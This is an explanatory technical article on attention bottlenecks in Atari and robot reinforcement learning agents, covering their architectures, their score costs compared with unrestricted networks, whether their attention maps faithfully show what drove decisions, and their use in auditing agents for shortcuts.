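# Attention bottlenecks in reinforcement learning agents: their cost in performance, the faithfulness of their maps, and their use in audits

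## What an attention bottleneck is and what it is meant to provide

An attention bottleneck is a part of an agent's neural network that observations must pass through before they can affect an action. It passes on only a weighted summary or a selected part of them. Designers build one into some reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each moment, the bottleneck assigns a weight to every location in the image, and these weights form an attention map, which appears over the image as bright and dark areas. The hope is that the bright areas mark what the agent based its decision on, so that a person debugging or approving the agent can check its reasons. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from Atari video games and from networks that are small by current standards.

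### The agent and its network

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and picks an action, such as moving the joystick left. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number such as the points just scored. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into either one action or a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. At a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a point scored now.

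Many agents also estimate value, the total reward to expect from the present situation onwards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures performance at the moment, from value, which measures it in the long run. In the game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the reward is zero while the ball falls, but the value is already lower if the paddle is too far away to reach it. The policy and the value estimate often share one network, so an attention map can reflect either. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* that their Atari agent often attended to the score display, which they connect with the value estimate. A bright area over the score may therefore be unrelated to the agent's choice of action.

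Between the pixels and the policy there is usually a convolutional network. Each of its layers slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The output is a feature map, a grid of locations that each hold a list of numbers. The region of the original image that can influence one location is that location's receptive field. For a chain of three layers, the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width as

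r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂,

where k is the width of a layer's filters and s is the stride, the distance a filter moves between one position and the next. The standard Atari network has filter widths of 8, 4 and 3 and strides of 4, 2 and 1, so r = 1 + 7 + 12 + 16 = 36 pixels. From a screen of 84 by 84 pixels it produces a grid of 7 by 7. Each of the 49 locations therefore depends on nearly a fifth of the screen, and neighbouring patches overlap heavily, since they start only 8 pixels apart. In practice the middle of the patch dominates: according to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, and the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Still, nothing stops a trained network from using the outskirts.

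A single frame leaves out a lot of information, such as which way a ball is moving. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes two common remedies. The designer can feed the network several recent frames at once, or give it a recurrent memory, which is a set of numbers that the network updates at each step from their old values and the new input. In the agents discussed below, this memory is usually an LSTM (long short-term memory).

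### Soft and hard attention

A bottleneck divides the agent into a selector, which decides what passes, and a controller, which chooses the action from what has passed. In soft attention the selector gives each location i a score eᵢ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function,

wᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)),

which makes every weight positive and makes them all add up to 1. The controller then receives the sum w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, where vᵢ is the list of numbers that the feature map holds at location i.

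If four locations have scores 3, 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 1 and 1. These sum to about 24.80, so the weights are about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The controller receives only the combined list 0.81v₁ + 0.11v₂ + 0.04v₃ + 0.04v₄, not the four separate lists. On the map, the first location is bright and the last two are almost black. The map can mislead because a location's contribution depends on its list as well as its weight. If v₁ is the number 1, v₄ is the number 20, and the other two are zero, the first and fourth locations each add about 0.81 to the sum, although the first weight is about twenty times the fourth.

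Hard attention uses the same weights as probabilities. The selector draws one location, and the controller receives only that location's content, which is v₁ in about 81 draws out of 100 and v₃ in about 4. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), a paper on image captioning networks, described both soft and hard attention. Soft attention is easier to train because the weighted sum changes smoothly with the scores, so the standard gradient method for neural networks works on the whole agent at once. A random draw does not change smoothly with the scores, so designers of hard attention have often used REINFORCE, a rule that treats the choice of location as an action. It raises the probability of choices that preceded a better result than expected and lowers the probability of those that preceded a worse one. The training signal is noisy because the rule also raises the probability of earlier choices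 that had no part in a good result.

A mask is a related tool, a set of numbers that multiply the input or the network's internal links to remove parts of the input or some of the links. The numbers can be limited to exactly 0 or 1, or can take values in between.

The first agents of this kind were built mainly to reduce computation, not to explain decisions. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) addressed the computation a convolutional network needs, which grows with the number of pixels. Its network took in a series of small "glimpses", chose the place of each by hard attention, and combined them in a recurrent memory. In a simple game called Catch, on a screen of 24 by 24 pixels, it saw only 6 by 6 pixels sharply, with two coarser views around them, and its best version caught the falling ball about 85% of the time. *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*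 (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) added attention to the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a Google DeepMind agent that plays Atari games by estimating the value of each possible action. It reduced DQN's 49 image locations to one summary of 256 numbers, which went to an LSTM. With soft attention the agent scored 7,263 points in the submarine game Seaquest, against 1,284 for DQN, but only 11 in Breakout, against 241. Part of the Breakout loss came with the memory, since a recurrent agent without attention scored 72. The hard-attention version scored 3,005 in Seaquest and never learned that the submarine has to surface for air, even though its convolutional layers started from those of the trained soft version. Sorokin and colleagues also wrote that the attention regions let a researcher monitor what the agent focuses on while it decides, a use that later work took up. Ten years later, Echchahed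 and Castro list interpretability as the advantage of attention-based methods and extra parameters as their drawback, but the Seaquest agent had fewer parameters than DQN, about 845,000 against 1.69 million.

### The argument for building the bottleneck in

Without a bottleneck, a policy can combine information from anywhere on the screen, so anyone who wants to know what mattered has to investigate afterwards. Post-hoc attribution methods estimate, after training, how much each part of the input influenced a decision, for example by blurring one patch at a time and recording how much the policy's output changes. The result is a saliency map, which gives each image location a score. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) divides the field into post-hoc and built-in saliency. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025)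 counts 15 works that take their saliency maps from attention mechanisms and 17 that perturb the image or trace gradients back through the network.

Building a bottleneck into the agent limits what can influence the action, rather than estimating what did. Anything that does not pass the bottleneck is excluded, so the reason for the action must lie inside the map. Mott and colleagues therefore hold that a built-in map gives more assurance that the attended regions caused the action than other saliency methods do. A dark area on the map rules out that part of the image, but a bright area shows only that some of its content was available to the controller, which may have ignored it.

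Written out, the argument needs three premises:

1. Nothing from the observation reaches the controller except through the bottleneck.
2. The content of each location describes only the corresponding part of the image.
3. The controller acts on the content that passes, and the choice of location is not itself a message.

If all of them hold, the action depends on the image only by way of the locations that carry weight.

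A builder can tell from an agent's design whether any information bypasses the bottleneck. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, the previous action and reward also go straight to the controller, but they carry little information about the screen. Memory is a more serious problem, because an action may depend on content that passed the bottleneck fifty steps earlier. For an agent with a recurrent controller, the limit therefore applies to all the maps since the start of the episode taken together, and the current map may leave out what decided the action. Soft attention also lets a little information through from every location, because softmax never yields a weight of exactly zero.

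How local the content is depends on the layers before the attention. With a receptive field of 36 pixels, a bright cell's content may come from a ball well to one side of the cell's centre. Mott and colleagues place a recurrent layer before the attention, which lets content spread further from one location to its neighbours over successive steps. Similarly, the lower layers of language models often mix the context of a whole sentence into each word before the attention weighs the words. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that attention weights were a better guide to importance in networks without such mixing.

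Whether the selector's choice of location carries a message depends on training, so the architecture alone can't show it. In many designs the selector processes the whole image, so it could compute the right action itself and encode it in the location it picks. This failure is known as encoding. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case, in which two networks together classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy although the selector passed on only one pixel.

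### Faithfulness, plausibility and audit

An encoding selector could still produce maps that look sensible, so a map's appearance is poor evidence that it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. They imagine a language system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because the type of highlight would show them which answers to trust, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human judgement nor user performance can measure faithfulness. They regard "inherently interpretable" as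 a claim that needs proof like any other, and they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their definitions and requires that a check of an explanation be able to refute it.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed for a range of language tasks that very different attention weights could yield equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to claim that the weights gave the reason for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They found that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic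 even where a reliable set of them existed. Both papers are about text, where the mixing of context is common, so their results are only a reason for caution about agents that act on images.

An audit is an examination of a trained agent, often by someone who did not build it, to find out whether it acts for reasons its designers would accept. The auditor mostly looks for shortcuts, which are features that predict reward in training but that the designers did not mean the agent to rely on. Suppose the enemies in a game always arrive when the score passes a round number. An agent could learn to dodge by using only the score display, and it would play well until the schedule changed. A faithful map would highlight the display and not the enemies, but an unfaithful one might highlight the enemies, and the auditor would then approve the agent.

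Anyone deciding whether to use a bottleneck therefore needs to answer three questions. How much score does the agent lose or gain compared with an unrestricted policy, an agent trained for the same task without a bottleneck? Does the map stay faithful under optimisation pressure, the push that training gives the network toward whatever raises the objective, whether or not the map stays informative? And does the map help an auditor find a shortcut that post-hoc attribution on an unrestricted policy would have missed? A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a map on a 7 by 7 grid can be entirely faithful but too coarse to distinguish the ball from the brick beside it. Evidence about actual users is scarce. Only 55 of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning in Saulières's survey included a user study.

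## Soft attention over image features: how to build it and what it costs

A soft attention bottleneck weights the locations of a feature map, then either sums them into one short list of numbers or passes them on separately. Summing restricts the controller far more and also seems to risk a larger drop in score. In Atari agents published in 2019, Mott and colleagues summed the locations, while Nikulin and colleagues tested a mask that keeps them separate.

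### From the frame to the action

At each step t, the agent of Mott and colleagues receives one colour frame X(t) of 210 by 160 pixels. A part of the network that they call the vision core turns it into a feature map O(t):

O(t), m(t) = vis(X(t), m(t − 1)),

where m is the core's own memory. According to the paper's list of layer sizes, the core has two convolutional layers, with filter widths of 8 and 4 and strides of 4 and 2. A convolutional LSTM follows, which is a recurrent layer whose memory is itself a grid. The output has 27 by 20 locations, 540 in all, with 128 numbers at each. This is much finer than the 49 locations of the standard Atari network. However, the convolutional LSTM spreads content from cell to cell, and with filters three cells wide it needs only about 26 steps to carry it from the top of the grid to the bottom. Since the agent acts on every fourth frame, that is less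 than two seconds of play.

The agent splits the 128 numbers at each location into a key of 8, which only helps set the attention weights, and 120 numbers of content that can pass through the bottleneck. Mott and colleagues call the content "values", a standard term in attention networks that is unrelated to expected reward. The agent appends the same 64 numbers, called the spatial basis, to both the key and the content to encode the location's place in the grid. This brings the key to 72 numbers and the content to 184.

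The weights depend on how well each key matches a query. A second LSTM, the policy core, holds the agent's memory of the game so far, and a small network Q turns its state s from the previous step into four queries of 72 numbers each:

q¹, …, q⁴ = Q(s(t − 1)).

The score of the location in row i and column j for query n is the inner product of the query and the key K, which means that the agent multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

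eⁿᵢⱼ = Σₗ qⁿₗ Kᵢⱼₗ.

A softmax over the whole grid turns the scores into an attention map Aⁿ, and the answer to the query is the usual weighted sum, here of the content lists V:

aⁿ = Σᵢⱼ Aⁿᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ.

Each attention head consists of a query, its map and its answer. This agent has four heads, so it produces four maps at every step. The four answers and four queries, along with the previous action and reward, pass through two ordinary layers into the policy core. The core's output gives the probability of each action and the value estimate, and its new state produces the next queries. Attention reduces the grid's 64,800 content numbers to 480, which the controller receives along with 256 numbers that describe position.

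The queries come from memory alone, which Mott and colleagues call top-down attention. The current frame can therefore change the map only through the keys. If an enemy appears, the queries can change in response only at the next step at the earliest.

Each score is the sum of a content part and a position part, so a query can select by content or by position. If its 64 position slots are zero, the query matches on content alone, and the position numbers in the answer show where the match is. If its 8 content slots are zero, the query selects a place, and the answer shows what is there. Mott and colleagues compared the sizes of the two parts in the racing game Enduro and found that one head tracked other cars mostly by content, while another covered the road just ahead of the player's car mostly by position.

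*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Lovering, 2019) describes a reimplementation of this agent, with code for the attention step and the spatial basis. The reimplementation normalises each query's map separately over the grid and resets both memories at the start of every episode. Lovering reports no scores and recommends looking elsewhere for a modern implementation.

### Why the sum loses position

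A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a ball produces the content list (5, 1) wherever it is, and the background produces zeros. If all the weight lies on the ball, the answer is (5, 1) whether the ball is on the left or the right. The controller could detect the ball from this answer but could not determine which way to move the paddle.

The spatial basis prevents this by giving every location a different set of extra numbers, which pass through the sum with the content. Each of them is the product of a vertical and a horizontal wave, for example

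Sᵢⱼ = cos(πui/h) · cos(πvj/w),

where h and w are the height and width of the grid, and u and v set how fast the waves vary. Mott and colleagues used four even and four odd waves in each direction, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 numbers per location.

For example, on a strip of eight columns, the horizontal wave with v = 1 is 0.71 at column 2 and −0.71 at column 6, so the answer now differs between a ball on the left and one on the right. But if the head splits its weight equally between balls at columns 2 and 6, the values average to 0, the same as for a single ball at column 4. The wave with v = 2 distinguishes these cases, because it averages 0 for the two balls and gives −1 for the single one. With more objects under one head, their positions become harder to work out from the averages, which is one reason to use several heads.

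### The scores on 57 games

Atari scores differ enormously in scale, so researchers usually convert them into human-normalised scores:

100% × (agent − random play) / (human − random play).

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human reference player gets 100%. Mott and colleagues trained a separate attention agent for each of 57 games and compared the results with two baselines that have no bottleneck. Both baselines use a deeper residual network, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the layer. The feedforward baseline picks its action directly from that network's output, while the LSTM baseline adds a memory of 256 units. The attention agent reached a median of 407% and a mean of 1,649%, compared with 284.5% and 1,480% for the feedforward baseline and 45% and 1,222% for the LSTM baseline.

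A lead over the LSTM baseline is weak evidence about the effect of attention. The baseline has a memory and no bottleneck, but it failed to learn many of the games and stayed below 10% in 20 of them. In Pong it scored 2%, while the same network without the LSTM scored 118%. In Alien the scores were 0.3% and 272%.

The medians are a poor guide to how attention compares with the feedforward baseline. In the paper's per-game table, attention scores higher on 26 games, lower on 26 and the same on 5. Each median depends only on the games in the middle of that agent's own ranking, and those games differ between the two agents. The reported medians, 407% for attention and 284.5% for the feedforward network, match the table if one of the lowest-scoring games is left out; over all 57 games they would be 401% and 275%. With that game left out, attention's median is the midpoint of its scores in Wizard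 of Wor and Name This Game, where the feedforward network scored 842% and 482%. The feedforward network's median is the midpoint of its scores in Enduro and Fishing Derby, where attention scored 275% and 281%. Attention was not ahead in any of these four games. The feedforward network beat the human reference player in 44 games, and the attention agent did so in 42.

The large differences go both ways:

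| Game | Feedforward | LSTM | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopper Command | 5,885% | 8,622% | 12% |
| Tennis | 307% | 154% | 0.7% |
| Kangaroo | 179% | 174% | 0.6% |
| Battle Zone | 152% | 216% | 2% |
| Seaquest | 9% | 0.6% | 547% |
| Berzerk | 40% | 354% | 1,844% |
| Amidar | 51% | 3% | 1,139% |

In the four games at the top, the attention agent barely learned to play, even though one of them, Battle Zone, was among the six games on which Mott and colleagues tuned its training settings. The LSTM baseline did well in all four, so memory itself was not the obstacle. The bottleneck or the shallower vision core could be responsible, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

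In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of the paper, one reviewer asked how such losses were possible, arguing that an agent could always spread its attention evenly over the screen and so should never do worse than one without attention. Mott and colleagues gave two reasons in their published reply. Evenly spread attention works like average pooling, which replaces the whole grid with its mean, and this blurs local detail. Learning may also be harder, because the agent must already be attending to the right place before it can connect a reward with what is there. The second reason fits the pattern of total failure in some games and normal play in others, because an agent that never finds the relevant object early in training gets no signal to look for it.

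The paper's appendix also has a table of scores for an attention agent and a feedforward network, each trained on all 57 games at once. For each, Mott and colleagues ran a population of 16 copies and let the training settings evolve. The attention agent did somewhat worse overall, scoring higher on 22 games, lower on 34 and the same on 1. Its median score in the table was 26%, compared with 32% for the feedforward network. In Boxing, the attention agent scored 33% and the feedforward network 677%, but in Krull the attention agent led by 883% to 547%.

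### Where the queries come from

To test whether top-down queries matter, Mott and colleagues trained two variants on seven games for two billion steps. One learns a fixed set of queries and uses them at every step. The other has no queries and weights each location by the Euclidean length of its key. In both variants, the vision core alone determines where the weight goes. The median score was 541% for the full agent and about 275% for each variant. The mean was 976% for the full agent, 615% for the fixed-query variant and 561% for the variant without queries.

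Mott and colleagues report a clear drop in six of the seven games, but their table shows one in only five, since all three agents scored about 275% in Enduro. That is probably close to the maximum score, because the feedforward and LSTM baselines stopped at the same figure. In Seaquest the order reversed, with fixed queries scoring 1,436% and the full agent 28%. Mott and colleagues attribute this to the regular pattern in which the enemies appear. But the full agent scored 547% in Seaquest in the main comparison, so two results for the same design differ by a factor of nearly twenty. The paper does not give the number of training runs per game. With variation this large, a single run per variant would not be enough to trust any one of the seven differences, although the gaps in Berzerk (1,154% against 285% and 334%) and Asteroids (541% against 88% and 126%) are wide.

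Another reviewer pointed out that top-down queries both carry information about the task as a whole and change over time, and that the test does not separate these two properties. The reviewer proposed a control whose attention changes with time but not with the agent's memory. Mott and colleagues answered that the convolutional LSTM already lets both variants change over time, though it carries information only from cell to cell. They did not run the control.

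Newer evidence comes from robot arms that learn by imitation, which means that they copy recorded demonstrations and receive no reward. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies*, used nearly the same recipe as Mott and colleagues: wave-based position numbers, softmax weights and a weighted sum. The query starts as a learned list z, which the state p of the robot's arm and gripper then adjusts:

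q = (1 + γ(p)) ⊙ z + β(p),

where γ and β are learned linear functions and ⊙ multiplies number by number. The module then repeats the look-up several times within one time step, and each time it adjusts the query with the content it has just collected. Unlike in the Atari agent, the final query therefore depends on the current image.

On six simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations each and three training runs, this module succeeded in 52.7% of attempts, against 30.9% for average pooling. Attention with a single learned query that ignores the robot's state reached 36.0%. When Wang and colleagues removed either the robot's state or the repeated look-up from their module, success fell by 6 or 8 percentage points. So a query that fits the situation helped moderately here too. However, none of the methods compared with the module received the whole feature map, so these results compare ways of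 compressing an image but don't show how much performance is lost to compression.

Wang and colleagues also ran into the learning problem that Mott and colleagues had suspected. A query with random starting values can settle on the wrong place, and because receptive fields are wide, that place often contains enough context to be rewarded anyway. To counter this, they added a weak training signal that pulls the attention towards the gripper's next key position and fades to zero over the first 5,000 training steps. It raised average success from 29.3% to 40.7% in a threading task, and from 46.2% to 52.7% over all six tasks. An Atari designer would need a similar hint about where to look, which is harder to get without demonstrations. The wide receptive fields also limit what one can conclude from the maps. In the main version of the module, the receptive field of one location is in theory 99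 pixels wide, while the image is only 76 pixels wide.

### A mask that keeps the locations apart

Free-Lunch Saliency, the design of Nikulin and colleagues, starts from the standard Atari network with its 7 by 7 grid of 64 numbers per location. A small attention module computes a score xᵢ for each location and turns it into a weight with the SoftPlus function,

wᵢ = ln(1 + exp(xᵢ)),

which is always positive and has no upper limit. The weights don't have to add up to 1. The network multiplies the 64 numbers at each location by that location's weight and hands all 49 lists, still separate, to the next layer. There is no recurrent memory, and a stack of four frames supplies the information about motion.

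Nikulin and colleagues trained five agents per game and design, with different random seeds (the starting values for everything random in a run), for 50 million steps each. They then evaluated every agent on 8,192 episodes. A variant with sum-pooling adds the 49 weighted lists together, much as Mott and colleagues do but without a spatial basis. They also built a version with smaller receptive fields, which gives sharper maps but needs so much memory that it is only practical with pooling. The mean scores were:

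| Game | Standard network | Mask, locations separate | Mask, sum-pooling | Sharper mask, sum-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |
| Parameters | 1,686,693 | 1,836,710 | 263,846 | 280,358 |

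When the locations were kept separate, the mask did not measurably lower the score. The apparent gain in Space Invaders is unreliable because the standard deviation was 13,230. Sum-pooling lowered the score in every game, by about half in BeamRider and by more than 60% in Enduro. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that this is because sum-pooling loses positions, such as those of the ball and paddle in Breakout. They mention the spatial basis of Mott and colleagues as a possible fix but did not try it.

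Pooling also made the network smaller. In the standard design, the next layer has 512 units and receives 49 × 64 = 3,136 numbers, which takes about 1.6 million weights. After pooling, it receives 64 numbers and needs about 33,000 weights. This layer accounts for the entire sevenfold difference in parameters between the two mask designs. The pooled agent might therefore have done worse because it lost information about position, because it was smaller, or because training settings that suited the large network did not suit the small one.

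Nikulin and colleagues present their two designs as a trade-off between score and sharp maps. The table suggests that most of the sharp version's loss in score comes from its pooling. When both masks use pooling, the sharper one scores higher in four of six games, slightly lower in Space Invaders, and clearly lower in BeamRider. If pooling could be done without lowering the score, a sharp map might reduce it much less than the comparison with the standard network implies.

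Requiring the weights to add up to 1 lowered scores in five games and raised the score in Space Invaders. Scores fell from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms Pacman and from 2,440 to 1,161 in Seaquest, and fell a little in BeamRider, Breakout and Enduro. Putting the module after the first convolutional layer, where receptive fields are smallest, left scores about the same but made the maps less coherent.

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, obtained a similar result on 57 games with Rainbow, a successor of DQN that combines several improvements. Their agent first cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, so that each location of the map corresponds to its own patch of pixels. It then multiplies the features by softmax weights, without summing them, and passes the result through ordinary overlapping convolutions. The median score was 157%, against 140% for the same agent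 without attention, and the means were 944% and 922%. (The paper's table swaps the median and mean labels for these rows, almost certainly by mistake.) Without the final overlapping layers, the median fell to 134%.

They also compared their agent with that of Mott and colleagues on six games. Their agent's mean score was 1,970%, against 1,797% for the older agent. They did not retrain the older agent because no code was available, and their figure for it matches the scores published in 2019. The six games (Pong, Space Invaders, Boxing, Ms Pacman, Defender and Breakout) included none of those in which the older agent collapsed.

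A mask of this kind barely lowers the agent's score because it removes very little information. Multiplying the 64 numbers at a location by the same positive weight leaves their ratios unchanged, and the next layer can make up for a small weight with large weights of its own. Nikulin and colleagues note that if all the module's parameters are zero, the mask equals ln 2, about 0.69, everywhere. The agent is then the standard network with slightly smaller features, and its map is uniformly grey. Training can always fall back on this solution, so there is little reason for the score to drop. The agent may therefore have used what was in an area that appears dark on the map.

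In Mott and colleagues' weighted sum, by contrast, a location with a tiny weight is mixed with hundreds of others, so the controller cannot single it out and amplify it. Dark areas of the map are therefore informative, and deleting the smallest weights left scores in four games broadly intact. However, this design is also the one with the collapses.

### Does pooling itself cost score?

Average pooling is equivalent to soft attention with equal weight on every location. It compresses the grid as much as any weighted sum does, but selects nothing and produces no map, so it shows the effect of compression alone. If the blurring that Mott and colleagues described were the main problem, average pooling should hurt performance badly.

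Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, improved a Rainbow agent's scores by putting average pooling between its convolutional layers and the rest of the agent, with no position numbers added. They trained it on Atari games for 200 million steps with five seeds. Scores rose for the residual network at several sizes, on the full set of 60 games, and also for the small three-layer network that Nikulin and colleagues had started from. Sokar and Castro attribute the gain to pooling's effect on the next layer, which otherwise has a very large number of incoming weights and many units that stop responding during training.

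Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Impoola*, using Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels that lets researchers test agents on levels they haven't seen. The largest pooled network scored 17% higher on new levels than the unpooled one, with 35% fewer parameters. The unpooled network had an advantage in only two games, Coinrun and Ninja, and mainly early in training. In both, the view stays centred on the player, so a position on the screen is also a position relative to the player. In other games, an agent that relies on absolute positions may memorise the training levels. Pooling to a 2 by 2 grid, which keeps rough positions, did better than no pooling in games with a fixed view, but not as well as full pooling.

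These results weaken both explanations for the losses of 2019, since neither compressing the grid nor having fewer parameters ruins an agent by itself. Some information about position may also survive the pooling, because convolutional layers can learn absolute positions from the zeros that many networks add around the edge of the image, as Trumpp and colleagues point out. The residual network adds these zeros, but the small network of Nikulin and colleagues does not, as its grid would not shrink to 7 by 7 if it did. This may be part of why pooling hurt the small network. The studies also differ in training algorithm, length of training and whether they sum or average the features. Difficulty learning where to attend now looks like the better explanation for the collapses in Chopper Command and similar games, though nobody in these studies tested it on those games.

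### What a fair comparison needs

Measuring how much a bottleneck lowers performance requires a working baseline that differs from the attention agent only in the bottleneck. The LSTM baseline of Mott and colleagues was broken, which made their attention agent look better by comparison. Checking the baseline's scores against published results for the same games would have exposed the problem. They also changed the depth of the vision layers and the memory when they added attention, so nobody can tell how much of any difference in performance is due to attention.

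Pooling removes many parameters, so to match the two networks in size, one can widen the pooled network or narrow the unpooled one. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, needs separate tuning for each network. Trumpp and colleagues tried five rates for both of theirs and call this step crucial when networks differ in size. It is also useful to train a third agent with the same pooled architecture and spatial basis as the attention agent, but with all attention weights fixed at the same value. Comparing it with the unpooled agent measures the performance lost to compression, and comparing it with the attention agent measures what selection adds or loses.

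Evaluation requires several random seeds, and five is a common minimum. One variant of Nikulin and colleagues' mask averaged 10,052 points in Seaquest with a standard deviation of 11,853, while nearly every other variant stayed below 2,500. A single lucky run could have made that variant look like a major improvement. Both 2025 pooling studies used five seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. They summarised results with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, which one extreme game can't distort. But this mean also excludes the worst quarter of the results, where collapses fall. Anyone approving an agent therefore needs the score for every game and a count of the games in which it failed to learn.

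A game's maximum score can hide differences between agents. Breakout's maximum is 864 because the bricks reappear only once. Nikulin and colleagues discovered this limit when no episode scored higher, and they patched the game so that the bricks kept reappearing. Scores then rose by up to 8%. The researchers also excluded Pong because good agents all reach its maximum of 21.

Researchers should fix the rules for choosing runs before training starts. Pham and Cangelosi repeated the training in games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge because some agents got stuck doing nothing. Retraining is reasonable for producing clear maps, but it hides failures if the repeated runs go into a score table. Wang and colleagues evaluated each simulated policy every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and reported its best result out of 50. This treats all methods alike but makes each look better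 than it would if the policy were chosen without knowing the evaluation results.

A comparison should also include conditions that differ from training, because attention may help only there. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) added attention with one learned query to 14 pretrained vision networks and trained robot policies by imitation on ten simulated tasks, with five seeds. Attention helped mainly when they changed the lighting or the texture of the table, and in some cases success tripled. The gain was largest for policies whose attention was concentrated and fell on task-relevant parts of the scene. Standard Atari tests use the same graphics in training and evaluation, so they would not detect such a gain.

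## Selecting a few image patches: how to build it and what it costs

A hard selector keeps a few patches of the image and, unlike soft attention, passes on no content from the rest. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) present AttentionAgent, which acts only on the positions of ten small patches. It did as well as much larger networks in two simple games. The drawbacks are that they had to train it without gradients and that its controller never receives the contents of the patches.

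### Choosing ten patches by vote

The agent shrinks each colour frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a window of 7 by 7 pixels across it in steps of 4. The window fits in 23 positions in each direction, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 overlapping patches. Each patch is a list of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers, because every pixel has red, green and blue values.

Two small layers turn each list into a key k of 4 numbers and a query q of 4 numbers. The agent then compares the key of every patch i with the query of every patch j:

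sᵢⱼ = (kᵢ · qⱼ) / √147.

A softmax over each row turns these scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The result is a matrix of 529 by 529, nearly 280,000 weights, which the agent computes with only 1,184 trained parameters. Tang and colleagues describe it as a vote. Each patch has one vote, which it divides among all the patches, including itself, and the sum of column j is the total that patch j receives:

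vⱼ = A₁ⱼ + A₂ⱼ + … + A₅₂₉ⱼ.

With three patches, the rows might be (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The column sums are then 0.6, 2.0 and 0.4, so the second patch has the highest score.

Of the 529 patches, the agent keeps the ten with the highest totals, which together cover at most 5% of the pixels. It scales the row and column of each patch's centre to between 0 and 1 and passes these 20 numbers to an LSTM with 16 units. The LSTM's memory lets it follow movement from frame to frame, and a last layer turns the LSTM's state into an action. The LSTM and the last layer have 2,483 parameters, bringing the agent's total to 3,667.

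The selector uses only the current frame, whereas the queries in the agent of Mott and colleagues come from memory. It also gets no information about where patches are, so patches with identical pixels get the same number of votes anywhere on the screen.

### Training by evolution

A ranking, like the random draw in hard attention, does not change smoothly with the parameters, so the standard gradient method fails. Suppose the tenth patch has 3.0 votes and the eleventh has 2.8. A small parameter change that lifts the eleventh to 2.9 leaves the same ten patches in place, so the controller receives the same 20 numbers and the gradient is zero. If the eleventh reaches 3.1, one pair of coordinates jumps to another part of the screen, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. Unlike the weights in soft attention, the votes never reach the controller, so the gradient method cannot improve the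 1,184 parameters that produce them.

Tang and colleagues therefore used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only a score for each complete agent. In each generation it does the following:

1. It draws 256 full sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess.
2. It runs each resulting agent for several episodes, 16 in one game and 5 in the other, and takes the mean score.
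3. It moves the centre of the distribution towards the sets that scored well, and widens or narrows the distribution in each direction according to where the good sets lay.

For the third step, CMA-ES keeps a covariance matrix, which records how the parameters vary together. With 3,667 parameters, this matrix has about 13 million entries. It would have about 200 billion for a network of 446,000 parameters, the size of one of the baselines below. A designer using this method therefore has to keep the agent tiny.

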